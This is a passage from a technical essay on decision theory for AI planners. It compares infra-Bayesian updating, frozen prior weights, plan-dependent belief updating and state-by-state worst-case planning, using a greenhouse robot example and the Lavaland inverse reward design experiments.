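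The infra-Bayesian update keeps all of $b_k$. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as part of a theory of learning under ambiguity. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule over a convex set of probability distributions. An agent that follows this rule can become inconsistent if it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. The infra-Bayesian update instead attaches a constant to each distribution. When the agent learns that an event has happened, it restricts each distribution to that event without rescaling it, and adds to the constant the reward that its plan would have earned if the event had not happened.

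For the robot, this produces $pV_k + b_k$ for each hypothesis. A final rescaling gives a sure reward of $x$ the value $x$:

$$U(\sigma) = \frac{\min_k\,[\,p\,V_k(\sigma) + b_k\,] - \min_k b_k}{p}.$$

In room 2, $p$ is ½ and $b$ is (1, 0), so the gamble is worth 1 and declining is worth 0. After herbs, $p$ is 1 and $b$ is (2, 0), so flowers are worth 2 and lavender 1. The robot keeps its plan in both problems, so it keeps the guarantees of ½ and 2. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied an equivalent rule in 1993.

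The update also stops an agent from tossing its coin repeatedly. Suppose two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coin has come up for the first. The other side of the coin would have led to the second option, so $p$ is ½ and $b$ is (0, ½). The total is then (½, ½) if the agent takes the first option, (0, 1) if it takes the second, and (¼, ¾) if it tosses again. The first option has the highest minimum, so the agent takes it.

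The bookkeeping is light. Let $V_k(s)$ now be the return of the original plan from state $s$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent sets

$$b_k \leftarrow b_k + p\, r_k(s,a) + \gamma p \sum_{s'' \ne s'} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s''), \qquad p \leftarrow \gamma\, p\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

If the plan randomises, the draw of the action counts as a separate chance event. The agent has to know what it would have done in branches that did not occur, which makes ties risky again. Suppose a plan returns 1 under A and 2 under B, and that in each of two equally likely rooms the agent could make a change that lowers the total under B by 1. Either change alone leaves the guarantee at 1, so the agent is indifferent in each room. But if it would make the change in both, the guarantee falls to 0. The agent can prevent this by keeping to the original plan when there is a tie, or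 by refusing dominated options.

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent never replans mid-course. It learns over many rounds, and when a round lasts several steps, a complete policy for that round counts as a single action.

### Freezing the weights on the hypotheses

A simpler method replaces the list of hypotheses with a single reward function. By minimax duality, there is a least favourable prior $\nu$ under which the maxmin plan is also best for an averaging agent. Averaging agents are consistent, so the robot can compute $\nu$ at the start, keep it fixed, and maximise the reward $\sum_k \nu_k r_k$.

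In the two-room problem, let the weight on A be 0.4. From the start, gambling averages 0.5 and declining averages 0.4. On arrival in room 2, gambling averages $0.4(-1) + 0.6(1) = 0.2$ and declining yields 0, so the robot still wants to gamble. The same weight also prevents a change of plan in the lavender problem, where flowers average 1.2 from the point of replanning on and lavender averages 1.

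Any weight on A from 0 to ½ is least favourable in both problems. A linear-programming solver returns such weights along with the plan, as the multipliers on the constraints for each hypothesis. But a solver that reports corner solutions returns either 0 or ½, and at ½ the gamble is only as good as declining.

When a plan requires randomisation, other plans always tie with it under a least favourable prior. If the robot may randomise over the three beds, the only such prior gives each hypothesis a weight of ½. Every plan then averages 5.5, including the one that fills all three beds with herbs and guarantees 0. The robot would therefore also need the randomised plan's action probabilities, and an agent that follows those is committed to the plan rather than replanning.

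Frozen weights also remove the agent's caution about anything the plan did not foresee. Suppose the robot finds a second gamble in room 2, ten times as large, worth −10 under A and +10 under B. With a weight of 0.4 on A, this gamble averages 2, so the robot takes it. A robot that carries $p$ and $b$ instead of frozen weights calculates totals of −4 under A and 5 under B for the large gamble. It prefers the small gamble, which brings both totals to ½.

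A smooth agent can freeze weights too. If its best policy returns $R_k$ under hypothesis $k$, the weights are proportional to $\mu_k\,\phi'(R_k)$, because no small change to that policy can then raise the weighted average return. In the greenhouse, the gamble returns ½ under both hypotheses, so the weights equal the agent's own beliefs. If A has a probability of 45%, the gamble is worth 0.1 on arrival, and the agent keeps its plan. If that probability is 50%, the agent's options tie.

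### Updating beliefs to protect the plan

Freezing one prior discards all the ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff ask how much of it an agent can keep. Their agent starts with a set of priors and the best available plan, $g$. When it learns that an event $E$ has happened, it drops some of the priors and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. They require only that $g$ remain at least as good as every feasible plan that coincides with it outside $E$.

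To find a suitable set, the agent first looks for a supporting prior $r$, one under which an averaging agent would not want to replace $g$ by any of those alternatives after $E$. It keeps $r$, and it may also keep any prior under which $g$ is worth at least as much, given $E$, as it is under $r$. If $C_E$ is the resulting set of updated priors and $f$ is an alternative, then

$$\min_{q \in C_E} \mathbb{E}_q[f] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{r}[f \mid E] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{r}[g \mid E] \;=\; \min_{q \in C_E} \mathbb{E}_q[g].$$

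Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every consistent rule that works by applying Bayes' rule to some of the priors has this form.

In the greenhouse, a weight on A supports the gamble if it is at most ½. The most cautious consistent rule keeps every weight from 0 to ½ and leaves the gamble tied with declining. If the robot starts from 0.4 instead, it keeps the weights from 0 to 0.4 and strictly prefers to gamble. If room 1 contains flowers instead of herbs, the best plan is to decline. Declining yields 0 under every weight, so the robot can keep them all. Its beliefs about Alice therefore depend on its earlier plan, even in the same room and after the same observation.

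No updating rule can avoid this dependence on the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show why with an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow, and a person who learns that the ball is not yellow. Applying Bayes' rule to every prior gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. They add a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red. Someone who planned to bet on black will keep that bet over the hedge only if the updated probability of black is at least 19/36. If yellow also pays, the person plans to bet on red instead, and will keep that bet only if the updated probability of black is at most 17/36, so no single set of beliefs meets both requirements.

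They also prove that maxmin agents cannot, in general, satisfy some stronger forms of consistency. For instance, no updating rule can always keep a strictly best plan strictly best. In their counterexample, yellow always pays 1, and the person can choose a bet that pays 1 on black and 2 on red, a bet that pays 3 on black and 0 on red, or any mixture of the two. Beforehand, the even mixture, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red, is strictly best. After learning "not yellow", the person prefers the mixture that pays 1.5 on either color if the lowest probability of black is below ½, and the bet that pays 3 on black and 0 on red if it is above ½. At exactly ½, these two tie with the even mixture. Frozen weights leave the same tie when a plan needs a coin.

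The approach also applies to preferences other than maxmin. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) characterises consistent updating for ambiguity-averse preferences in general, and covers the smooth model, variational preferences and minimax regret with multiple priors. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for the maxmin case, which take the available options or the original plan as an input.

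The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent derived another plan-dependent rule from robust control, a branch of engineering that deals with errors in models. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the agent starts with every model within a certain distance of a reference model, as measured by relative entropy. It finds its best plan and the model $Q^*$ that is worst for that plan. Later, it measures how far $Q^*$ is from the reference model given what has happened so far, and keeps only the models within that distance.

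This condition restricts only comparisons with the chosen plan. If another plan coincides with the chosen one up to now, and the agent will rank it at least as high next period whatever happens, then the agent must already rank it at least as high. The agent can still reverse its ranking of two plans it did not choose.

Like the greenhouse robot, such an agent responds to branches that never occurred. Epstein and Schneider compare two savings problems whose prices differ in one of two possible events. Initial wealth may also differ, but the agent has the same wealth left after its first period of consumption. If the other event happens, the agent has the same wealth and faces the same prices from then on in both problems, yet it makes different choices. They add that if the aim were only to justify the chosen plan, the single prior $Q^*$ would do just as well. The reason to keep a set of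 models must therefore be how the agent behaves in other problems.

The outcome here also depends on which set of distributions the robot uses. One alternative is the set of all joint distributions of rooms and wishes within some positive distance of the one that makes all four combinations equally likely. Like the rectangular hull, it includes distributions in which Alice's wishes depend on the room. However small the distance, the robot then ranks declining above the gamble from the start, and the rule would preserve that plan, which guarantees 0.

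### Fitting later risk measures to a policy

All of these methods begin with a plan that is best by some criterion. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, can by contrast begin with almost any policy and construct later criteria that make it consistent. They work with risk measures, which turn a random cost into a single number, such as its expected value or a quantile. The probabilities are known, so they study risk rather than ambiguity, but the difficulty is similar. A policy that minimises the risk of the total cost may not later minimise the risk of the remaining cost.

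Splitting the original measure into one measure per stage would remove the inconsistency, but Shapiro and Li point out that this is seldom possible. Coherent measures are a standard class that rewards diversification. Among those that depend only on the distribution of costs, only the expectation and the worst case split into stage measures of the same kind.

Their alternative starts from a policy $\bar\pi$ whose immediate cost is $\bar Z(s')$ if the next state is $s'$. For each rival policy $\pi$, they take a set $C_\pi$ of next states, with positive probability, in which $\bar\pi$ costs no more than $\pi$. The new measure of a cost $Z$ is

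$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(Z) = \sup_{\pi}\ \mathcal R_{C_\pi}\big(Z - \bar Z\big),$$

where $\mathcal R_{C_\pi}$ is the original measure restricted to outcomes in $C_\pi$. Subtracting $\bar Z$ gives the chosen policy a score of 0 at every step. A rival scores at least 0, because on its own set $C_\pi$ it costs at least as much as $\bar\pi$. Working backwards from the last step, $\bar\pi$ is then optimal in every state.

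The construction needs a set $C_\pi$ for every rival, and it compares only immediate costs, so it excludes policies that accept a sure extra cost now to save more later. The condition is otherwise weak. In room 2, if Alice's verdict is treated as the next state and both hypotheses have some probability, the construction can hold the robot to gambling, because gambling does better than declining if she wants flowers. It can also hold the robot to declining, because declining does better if she wants herbs. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the policy, so a designer who uses them still needs the original criterion to decide which policy to hold the robot to.

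## Does rational choice require dynamic consistency?

Methods that hold a robot to its plan are useful only if the robot ought to keep that plan. In room 2 of the greenhouse, the committed robot digs up herbs and risks a loss of 1 because of a reward it would have collected in a room it never entered. Some theorists see nothing wrong with this, while others think it shows that the designer should have chosen a different criterion.

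### Four premises that cannot all hold

Suppose an agent may learn that an event $E$ has happened. Write $fEh$ for the plan that pays what $f$ pays if $E$ happens and what $h$ pays otherwise. A consequentialist that has learned $E$ ignores $h$, so its ranking of $f$ and $g$ at that point, written $\succsim_E$, is the same whatever $h$ is. Dynamic consistency requires the ranking at the start to match the later one. Together they give, for any $h$ and $k$,

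$$fEh \succsim gEh \iff f \succsim_E g \iff fEk \succsim gEk.$$

This is Savage's sure-thing principle for the event $E$. If information can arrive in any order, the principle must hold for every event, but Ellsberg's choices violate it. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore cannot be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist if information can arrive in any order. The argument also assumes that the agent judges a plan only by what it pays in each state of the world, regardless of how many steps the plan takes. Siniscalchi calls this assumption substantive in *Two out of three ain't bad*.

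In the greenhouse, $E$ is the robot's arrival in room 2 and $h$ is whatever room 1 contains. The maxmin plan is to gamble if room 1 contains herbs and decline if it contains flowers, so it violates the principle.

Peter Hammond gave a general version of the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He requires an agent to act in any part of a decision tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. He also requires that the shape of the tree not affect which of the feasible consequences the agent ends up with. He calls this second condition "consequentialism", using the word in a different sense. If both conditions hold in every possible tree, the sure-thing principle follows, and adding continuity yields expected utility.

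Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton reached a slightly weaker conclusion in 1993. According to Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos's *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (2017), the result was that an agent must be probabilistically sophisticated to be consistent under every possible flow of information. Such an agent assigns one probability to each event and cares only about the resulting probability of each outcome. It can still violate expected utility in how it treats risk, but it cannot be averse to ambiguity.

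A 2009 exchange in *Economics and Philosophy* covered most of the possible responses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) began it with *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, which argues against ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi replied by defending agents that are dynamically inconsistent and know it. Machina had already given up consequentialism in 1989, and Epstein and Schneider fix in advance the order in which information arrives. With herbs in room 1, these positions lead to the following behaviour.

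| Premise given up | Proponent | What the robot does | Guarantee from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Al-Najjar and Weinstein | Gambles if A (herbs) has a probability below ½, declines if above | ½ or 0 |
| Dynamic consistency | Siniscalchi | Would like to gamble, but foresees that it will decline | 0 |
| Consequentialism | Machina | Plans to gamble and does so | ½ |
| Free order of news | Epstein and Schneider | Plans to decline and does so | 0 |

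### The case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after hearing an analysis that adds no new information. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft of their paper, they argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices should be embarrassed by them after seeing what the same preferences imply over time, even though the choices may seem to pass the test when made only once.

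A naive agent can end up with less in every state of the world. Suppose the robot can commit for free to declining in room 2, or pay a small fee $\varepsilon$ to keep both options. It plans to gamble, so it pays. On arrival it declines, and its expected return is $1-\varepsilon$ if Alice wants herbs and $-\varepsilon$ if she wants flowers. Had it committed for free, it would have got 1 and 0 respectively. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational.

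An agent that keeps to its plan faces a different criticism, that its choices can depend on sunk costs. In one example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may first pay 3 to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. They then hear whether the drawn ball is yellow, and if it is not, they bet on black or red for a prize of 10. The best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which guarantees an expected $20/3 - 3 = 11/3$. If the price were above $10/3$, the best plan would be not to pay and to bet on black. The person's bet therefore depends on whether they have already paid, though economics teachers tell students to ignore sunk costs.

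Siniscalchi replies that the cost has no direct effect on the bet. Even if the cost is zero and we look at each branch separately, the person still bets on red with the yellow prize and on black without it. The bet depends on a prize the person would have won on yellow, just as the robot's gamble depends on room 1. So the example doesn't show a fault separate from the one already in dispute.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people make Ellsberg's choices. In daily life an opponent can often manipulate the odds, so caution helps, and people carry the habit into experiments where nobody can. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, in several countries and age groups, would all make this mistake. For a robot, the explanation is more relevant than how common the choices are among people, which matters little. A robot following the maxmin rule guards against Alice as if she chose her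 wishes to spite it. She does not, so a designer who wants caution needs some other reason for it.

### Averaging, or refusing to rank

A designer who accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument can have the robot average over the hypotheses. The robot will then be dynamically consistent and consequentialist regardless of the order in which it receives information.

The usual reply, that averaging ignores how widely returns vary across hypotheses, is weaker than it looks on its own. If returns already measure everything Alice cares about and the weights are right, she should prefer the direct route across the lava, which averages 6, to a certain 4. The stronger reply is that the weights may have no basis. The averaging robot gambles in room 2 if herbs have a weight of 0.49, but at 0.51 it declines, and Alice then gets nothing if she wants flowers. The weight on harmful lava also comes straight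 from the prior.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that choosing a prior in such cases is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit that one lacks the information to choose. They see rationality as a compromise between internal coherence and justification. The averaging robot is coherent, but nobody can justify the number that determines its actions. This argument weakens as evidence accumulates. If the robot had watched Alice plant hundreds of beds, its weights would have a basis, and there would be little reason to use the maxmin rule.

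Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, notes that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument can be reversed. If ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties it causes over time may be real ones that people have to get used to. But he agrees with them that existing theories do not show that ambiguity aversion is rational. He starts instead from incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every reasonable prior. The greenhouse robot would then have no preference between gambling and declining, either at the start or in room 2, so it would have no preference to reverse.

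But it still has to act in room 2. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, study a rule many people would find natural. A minister follows the experts when they all agree and otherwise picks the policy whose worst forecast is best. The second half of this rule is maxmin, so the inconsistency returns once information arrives in stages.

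Nehring would settle such cases by how robust a choice is, which depends on the other options available. His example is a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each demand a separate faith. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a different one does and −1 if none does. With $m$ faiths and no reason to favour any of them, picking one at random has an expected value of $-11 + 20/m$ if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a random faith is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. Nehring's gambler concludes that he has no good grounds for choosing any particular faith, although he would have found a faith attractive if it had been the only one. Nehring accepts that robust choice violates the usual rules of choice consistency, and a designer would have to decide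 whether giving these up is any easier to defend than giving up dynamic consistency.

### Living with inconsistency

Siniscalchi denies that a dynamically inconsistent person contradicts themselves. In his view, a person who prefers the plan to gamble prefers a decision problem in which gambling is the only option left in room 2. When they prefer to decline on arrival, they are comparing two available actions. Dynamic consistency is the further assumption that these preferences match.

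Siniscalchi uses this distinction to answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism that sophisticated agents sometimes choose not to receive free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare such an agent to a statistician who refuses to look at the data. Siniscalchi replies that refusing the information also lets the agent commit itself. If the agent could commit to a complete plan, information would never make it worse off, because it could commit to ignoring what it learned.

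His example uses an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion, with a prize of 10. Without any news, a person can bet either on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and the better of these guarantees an expected $10/3$. They can instead first hear whether the ball is yellow, then bet on yellow if it is and on red if it is not, which guarantees an expected $20/3$. But after hearing "not yellow", they prefer to bet on black. They foresee this, so the news is worth nothing to them, although it would be worth $10/3$ if they could commit to betting on red.

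Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate this defence. They think it is reasonable for smokers to throw away their cigarettes, because nobody can reason a craving away. But people construct models of uncertainty to help them think, and they can replace a model if they dislike its results. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should consider only preferences that a person has already had time to reconsider. If the person still prefers black after learning "not yellow", calling this unreasonable only expresses the critic's own taste.

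This answer works better for people than for robots. The robot's preference in room 2 comes from a rule that its designer wrote and can replace, not from a craving or a considered judgement. It would be odd to build a robot that would give up reward to have its own options disabled when the designer could build one that follows its plan. Siniscalchi's approach makes more sense when the designer cannot change how the robot replans, for instance because another company supplied that component. Predicting the later choice is then the best the designer can do.

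### Counting the room the robot did not enter

Machina replies that arguments like Hammond's assume what they set out to prove. An agent that violates expected utility doesn't evaluate the branches of a decision tree separately. Critics who ignore the rest of the tree once the agent reaches a branch impose a separability that the agent never accepted, and then blame the agent for the resulting inconsistency.

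In his view, a risk that someone has already borne can still affect what they reasonably prefer next, just as a meal they have eaten can. Nobody thinks it irrational for a person who had fish for lunch to want something else for dinner. By the same reasoning, the loser of a fair coin toss can be refused another toss because they have already had a fair chance.

Machina was writing about known probabilities, and Siniscalchi argues that the position is harder to defend under ambiguity. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red and the rest are yellow. One ball is drawn, and a person is told whether it is yellow. If it is not, they bet on black or red for a prize of 1. If yellow pays 1, betting on red is among the best plans, and one of Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules keeps it optimal by discarding every prior except the one that gives each colour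 a probability of one third. If yellow pays 0, the best plan is to bet on black, and the rule keeps all the priors. The person therefore perceives ambiguity only in the second case, despite hearing the same news about the same urn. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback, because most accounts treat ambiguity as a matter of what information a person has.

The objection applies to rules that preserve a plan by discarding beliefs. A robot can instead keep every hypothesis and keep track of the constants $b_k$, which record past rewards and branches not taken. The rest of the tree then affects only the robot's calculation of what Alice stands to receive, not its view of what she might want.

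The question remains whether room 1 should count at all. It is easier to see why past rewards should count. If the robot has already planted herbs, they are in Alice's garden, and a robot that ignores them when choosing the next plant miscounts what she has. But in the two-room problem, the herbs in room 1 do not exist. If Alice wants herbs, the gamble leaves her 1 worse off, with nothing to compensate her.

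The gamble is easiest to defend when the robot will run many times. Over a hundred greenhouses, it will enter each room about fifty times. Gambling gives Alice about 50 in total whatever she wants, whereas declining gives her about 100 if she wants herbs and nothing if she wants flowers. With a single greenhouse, the robot enters only one room, and the guarantee of ½ is only an expectation over a coin that has already landed. Someone who sees no value in that expectation has no reason to gamble.

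### Fixing the order of news

Epstein and Schneider call dynamic consistency intuitive in a wide range of situations, but they concede that it may be limiting and don't claim that rationality always requires it. Their theory takes the order in which information arrives as given and concerns agents that cannot fully commit to a future course of action.

For such agents, their position sacrifices nothing in the two-room problem, because a robot that cannot bind itself will decline in room 2 whatever it planned, and so could never have guaranteed ½. In other problems, it can lower the guarantee. Suppose the robot has no choice to make in either room, and will plant two square metres of herbs in room 1 or two of flowers in room 2. Its expected return is then 1 whatever Alice wants. On the rectangular hull this plan is worth 0, because the hull includes the possibility that Alice wants the wrong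 plant in whichever room the robot enters. If the robot can instead plant half a square metre of lavender outside, for a return of ½, it will do so if it plans on the hull, whereas a sophisticated robot will enter the greenhouse. Neither robot could change its plan inside, so planning on the hull halves the guaranteed expected return without preventing any inconsistency.

Defenders of this approach accept that the agent plans with probabilities it has reason to reject. Riedel and colleagues study agents with objective but imprecise information about the odds. To stay consistent, such an agent may have to include priors that its information rules out. They call this a sign of sophistication, since the agent adjusts its initial preferences just enough to avoid inconsistency later. Bastianello and colleagues likewise add imaginary experts to the minister's panel until it is rectangular. They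 note that listening to a single expert would also avoid inconsistency, but there seems to be no objective way to pick the best one.

Adding experts makes sense if the minister will have to defend the policy again after each piece of news. If the minister decides once and cannot revise the decision, the imaginary experts make the policy more cautious, but any regret they prevent could not have changed it.

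### Whose standpoint counts

Suppose a reviewer must approve the robot's policy before the coin flip, without knowing what Alice wants. The reviewer may well insist on the gamble, but an inspector who enters room 2 may well object to it. Both have calculated correctly from the same evidence about Alice, so neither can persuade the other by sharing information.

The case for the reviewer's standpoint is strong when one policy serves many owners. If some want herbs and others want flowers, a robot that declines gives the owners who want flowers nothing in either room, while a robot that gambles gives every owner an expected ½. An inspector who saw only the second rooms of owners who want herbs would see only damage and miss what the policy does for everyone else.

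The inspector's standpoint matters because the inspector can intervene. If the inspector will switch the robot off as soon as it starts to dig, the plan to gamble guarantees 0, and the reviewer should instead approve a quarter of a square metre of lavender outside. A reviewer who wants the better guarantee therefore has to decide in advance who will have authority in room 2 and what they will know. Giving the inspector the same record of room 1 that a consistent robot carries would help. The inspector should still overrule the plan if they find something the plan didn't cover.

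Alice's view of the gamble doesn't change. If she wants herbs, she opposes it before and after the coin flip, and if she wants flowers, she favors it both times. Only people and robots that don't know what she wants need a guarantee. If the robot could ask her on reaching room 2, it would decline the gamble when she wants herbs and take it when she wants flowers. Its expected return would be 1 for herbs and ½ for flowers, in each case at least as high as under either plan.

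## State-by-state approximations in practice

If the robot took the worst case separately in every state, the reviewer and the inspector would both calculate that it should decline the gamble in room 2, and the robot would plan from the start to do so. Many practical planners work this way, mainly because it is convenient.

The step-level worst case reduces to a single reward function, so value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly, works without modification. Reinforcement learning also works unmodified, since the agent learns by trial and error and needs only a reward after each step. The linear program for the whole-plan worst case needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, which is impractical for a robot that steers by camera images.

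### The Lavaland comparison

The best-known evidence for the state-by-state method comes from inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, and the main measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot touched the lava.

The experiment has four versions. In the simplest, the robot can read each cell's terrain directly. In the second, two sensors classify every cell. Their labels always match in training, but on the test maps one sensor labels lava as grass and the other labels it as a target. In the remaining two, the robot gets 50-dimensional observations, either raw or through a classifier that distinguishes only dirt, grass and targets.

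Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods on the first two versions. Taking the minimum at each time step instead of once per trajectory made the biggest difference, and they call the per-step method "substantially more robust". The evidence is thin because they describe the comparison as initial and internal and show the result only as a bar chart.

They suspect the advantage comes from planning with a finite sample of weight vectors. The trajectory-wide minimum works well only if a single sampled vector is bad for every terrain, whereas the step-level minimum needs only one bad vector for each terrain.

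An invented example shows how this can go wrong. As before, the direct route crosses two lava cells, and the detour's extra travel reduces the reward by 6. The robot has drawn only the first two weight vectors in the table.

| Weights | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Target 20, lava −8 (sampled) | 4 | 14 |
| Target 3, lava 0 (sampled) | 3 | −3 |
| Target 3, lava −8 (not sampled) | −13 | −3 |

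The trajectory-wide minimum over the sample is 3 for the direct route and −3 for the detour, so the robot drives through the lava. The only sampled vector that makes lava harmful also makes the target very valuable, which offsets the harm. The step-level minimum combines the lower target value with the lower lava value, giving −13 for the direct route and −3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

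Training provides no information about lava, so the third vector is as legitimate as the others unless the prior links the two weights. Without such a link, the step-level planner restores a possible combination that the sample happened to miss.

This holds more generally when each cell has a single terrain and the robot subtracts no reference value. If a trajectory crosses $n_j$ cells of terrain $j$, and sample $i$ gives that terrain the weight $w_{ij}$, its step-level value is

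$$\sum_j n_j \min_i w_{ij}.$$

This is also the trajectory-wide worst case over a box of weight vectors, in which each terrain's weight can vary independently down to its lowest sampled value. If the designer's uncertainty has this shape, the same weight vector is worst in every state, so the state-by-state method gives the same result as taking the worst case over the whole trajectory.

The number of samples needed to draw that vector directly grows quickly with the number of terrains. Suppose the robot draws ten samples for five unfamiliar terrains, each independently harmful with probability ½. There is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is harmful in at least one sample, but only a 27% chance that all five are harmful in the same sample. With ten terrains, a 95% chance of seeing each terrain harmful at least once takes 8 samples, while a 95% chance of seeing all ten harmful together takes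 more than 3,000.

If this explanation is right, the comparison is better evidence about small samples than about whether to take the worst case in each state or over the whole trajectory. A trajectory-wide planner could avoid the problem by searching all plausible weights, and would still benefit from any real link between them.

The two-sensor version gives a different reason for caution. Training cannot show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so suppose the weights on "sensor 1 detects a target" and "sensor 2 detects a target" are uncertain but add up to 1. A plan that visits one cell where only sensor 1 detects a target and another where only sensor 2 does then earns 1 under every hypothesis, so the trajectory-wide planner treats it as safe. But if both cells are lava, every hypothesis is wrong and visiting both gives no protection. The step-level planner gives this plan a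 value of 0 and prefers a cell where both sensors detect a target.

The main measure also favours caution because it counts contact with lava but not the reward the robot gives up to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

### Penalising variance in each state

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) measured this lost reward. His robot moves through 12-by-12 grids and learns what its designer wants by asking which of several reward functions works best in each grid. A program with access to the true reward function simulates the designer's answers. The robot plans cautiously using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that needs a reward for each step.

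Liampas compared four step-level rewards: the minimum over 10 sampled reward functions, the minimum over 100, the average minus the variance, and the average minus 100 times the variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of high true reward and low uncertainty, and approached optimal performance fastest. He did not test a trajectory-wide planner, so his results don't show whether the Lavaland comparison would have the same outcome in his grids.

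While the robot was unsure of the reward, its cautious routes earned much less than the optimum. It often stayed near its starting point, a failure Liampas calls "blindness to success". The loss disappeared once the robot had almost learned the true reward function, which was about when an ordinary averaging planner became optimal.

Taking the minimum over more samples gives a lower reward estimate. If a cell's reward is normally distributed, the lowest of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. A designer who adds samples to improve accuracy therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

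A variance penalty has a different defect, because the variances of coupled rewards do not simply add. In the original lava problem, adding the variances of the two lava cells gives 24 for the direct route, half the true figure of 48. With a penalty of 0.06 times the variance, the step-level planner values the direct route at 4.56, prefers it to the detour's certain 4, and crosses the lava. With the true variance, the direct route would be worth 3.12 and the robot would take the detour.

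When rewards offset each other, a step-level variance penalty makes the robot overestimate the danger instead. Cells A and B, which hedged each other in an earlier example, each have a variance of ¼ if the two hypotheses are equally likely, but their total never varies. The penalty can therefore err in either direction, including underestimating the danger, whereas a step-level minimum can only make the robot underestimate its guarantee.

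### What the rectangular hull costs

The loss from ignoring coupling is easiest to calculate for the ball of reward functions described earlier, where the vector of errors in the written rewards $r_0$ has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues describe such balls in a way that helps to explain the cost. They work with uncertain transitions, but the idea carries over to rewards. The ball is a union of boxes, each of which allows an error of up to $b(s,a)$ at every pair, where the vector $b$ has length at most $\alpha$. The adversary divides this budget among the pairs and reduces the return by

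$$\max_{\lVert b\rVert_2 \le \alpha}\ \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,b(s,a) = \alpha\,\lVert d\rVert_2.$$

The loss is largest when the errors are proportional to how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The (s,a)-rectangular hull instead allows an error of $\alpha$ at every pair at once, so the worst-case loss is $\alpha\lVert d\rVert_1$, which equals $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy.

If a policy visits $N$ state-action pairs equally often, the second loss is $\sqrt N$ times the first. The table gives the figures for $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2,000 states with five actions each, so $N = 10{,}000$. The formula for the s-rectangular hull follows from a table of penalties by Gadot and colleagues.

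| Set of rewards | Loss in the worst case | Loss with even visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | $\alpha\lVert d\rVert_2$ | 1 |
| s-rectangular hull | $\alpha\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s)\rVert_2$ | 44.7 |
| (s,a)-rectangular hull | $\alpha\lVert d\rVert_1$ | 100 |

The factor of 100 is the maximum for 10,000 pairs. A policy that always visits the same pair loses the same amount under all three sets.

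The agent's guarantee depends on how far the set extends in the direction of the agent's occupancy measure, and in ten dimensions the two losses differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the excess caution by volume, which makes the difference look larger. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it, and the fraction falls exponentially as dimensions are added.

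The hull can also lead the agent to choose a worse policy. This happens in the earlier one-period choice between written rewards of 1 and 0.9, with $\alpha = 0.5$, if 99 actions are worth 0.9 instead of one. On the (s,a)-rectangular hull, the agent still takes the first action and is guaranteed 0.5. Choosing all 100 actions with equal probability would guarantee 0.85 over the ball. The hull gives the correct value for the chosen policy but undervalues the better one, so the agent rejects it. The s-rectangular hull avoids this loss because, with only one state, it is the same as the ball.

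The $\sqrt N$ figure assumes a fixed total error. If instead the written reward is off by about $\sigma$ at every pair, the total error is about $\sigma\sqrt N$, so the ball must grow with $N$ to include it. For a policy that visits all pairs equally often, the worst-case loss over this ball is $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, the same as for a box that allows an error of $\sigma$ at each pair. For a policy that keeps visiting one pair, the ball is more pessimistic than the box by a factor of $\sqrt N$. A rectangular set can therefore be much more cautious than a small coupled set it replaces, but it isn't always more cautious than the coupled set a designer would otherwise use.

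### Training against a coupled ball

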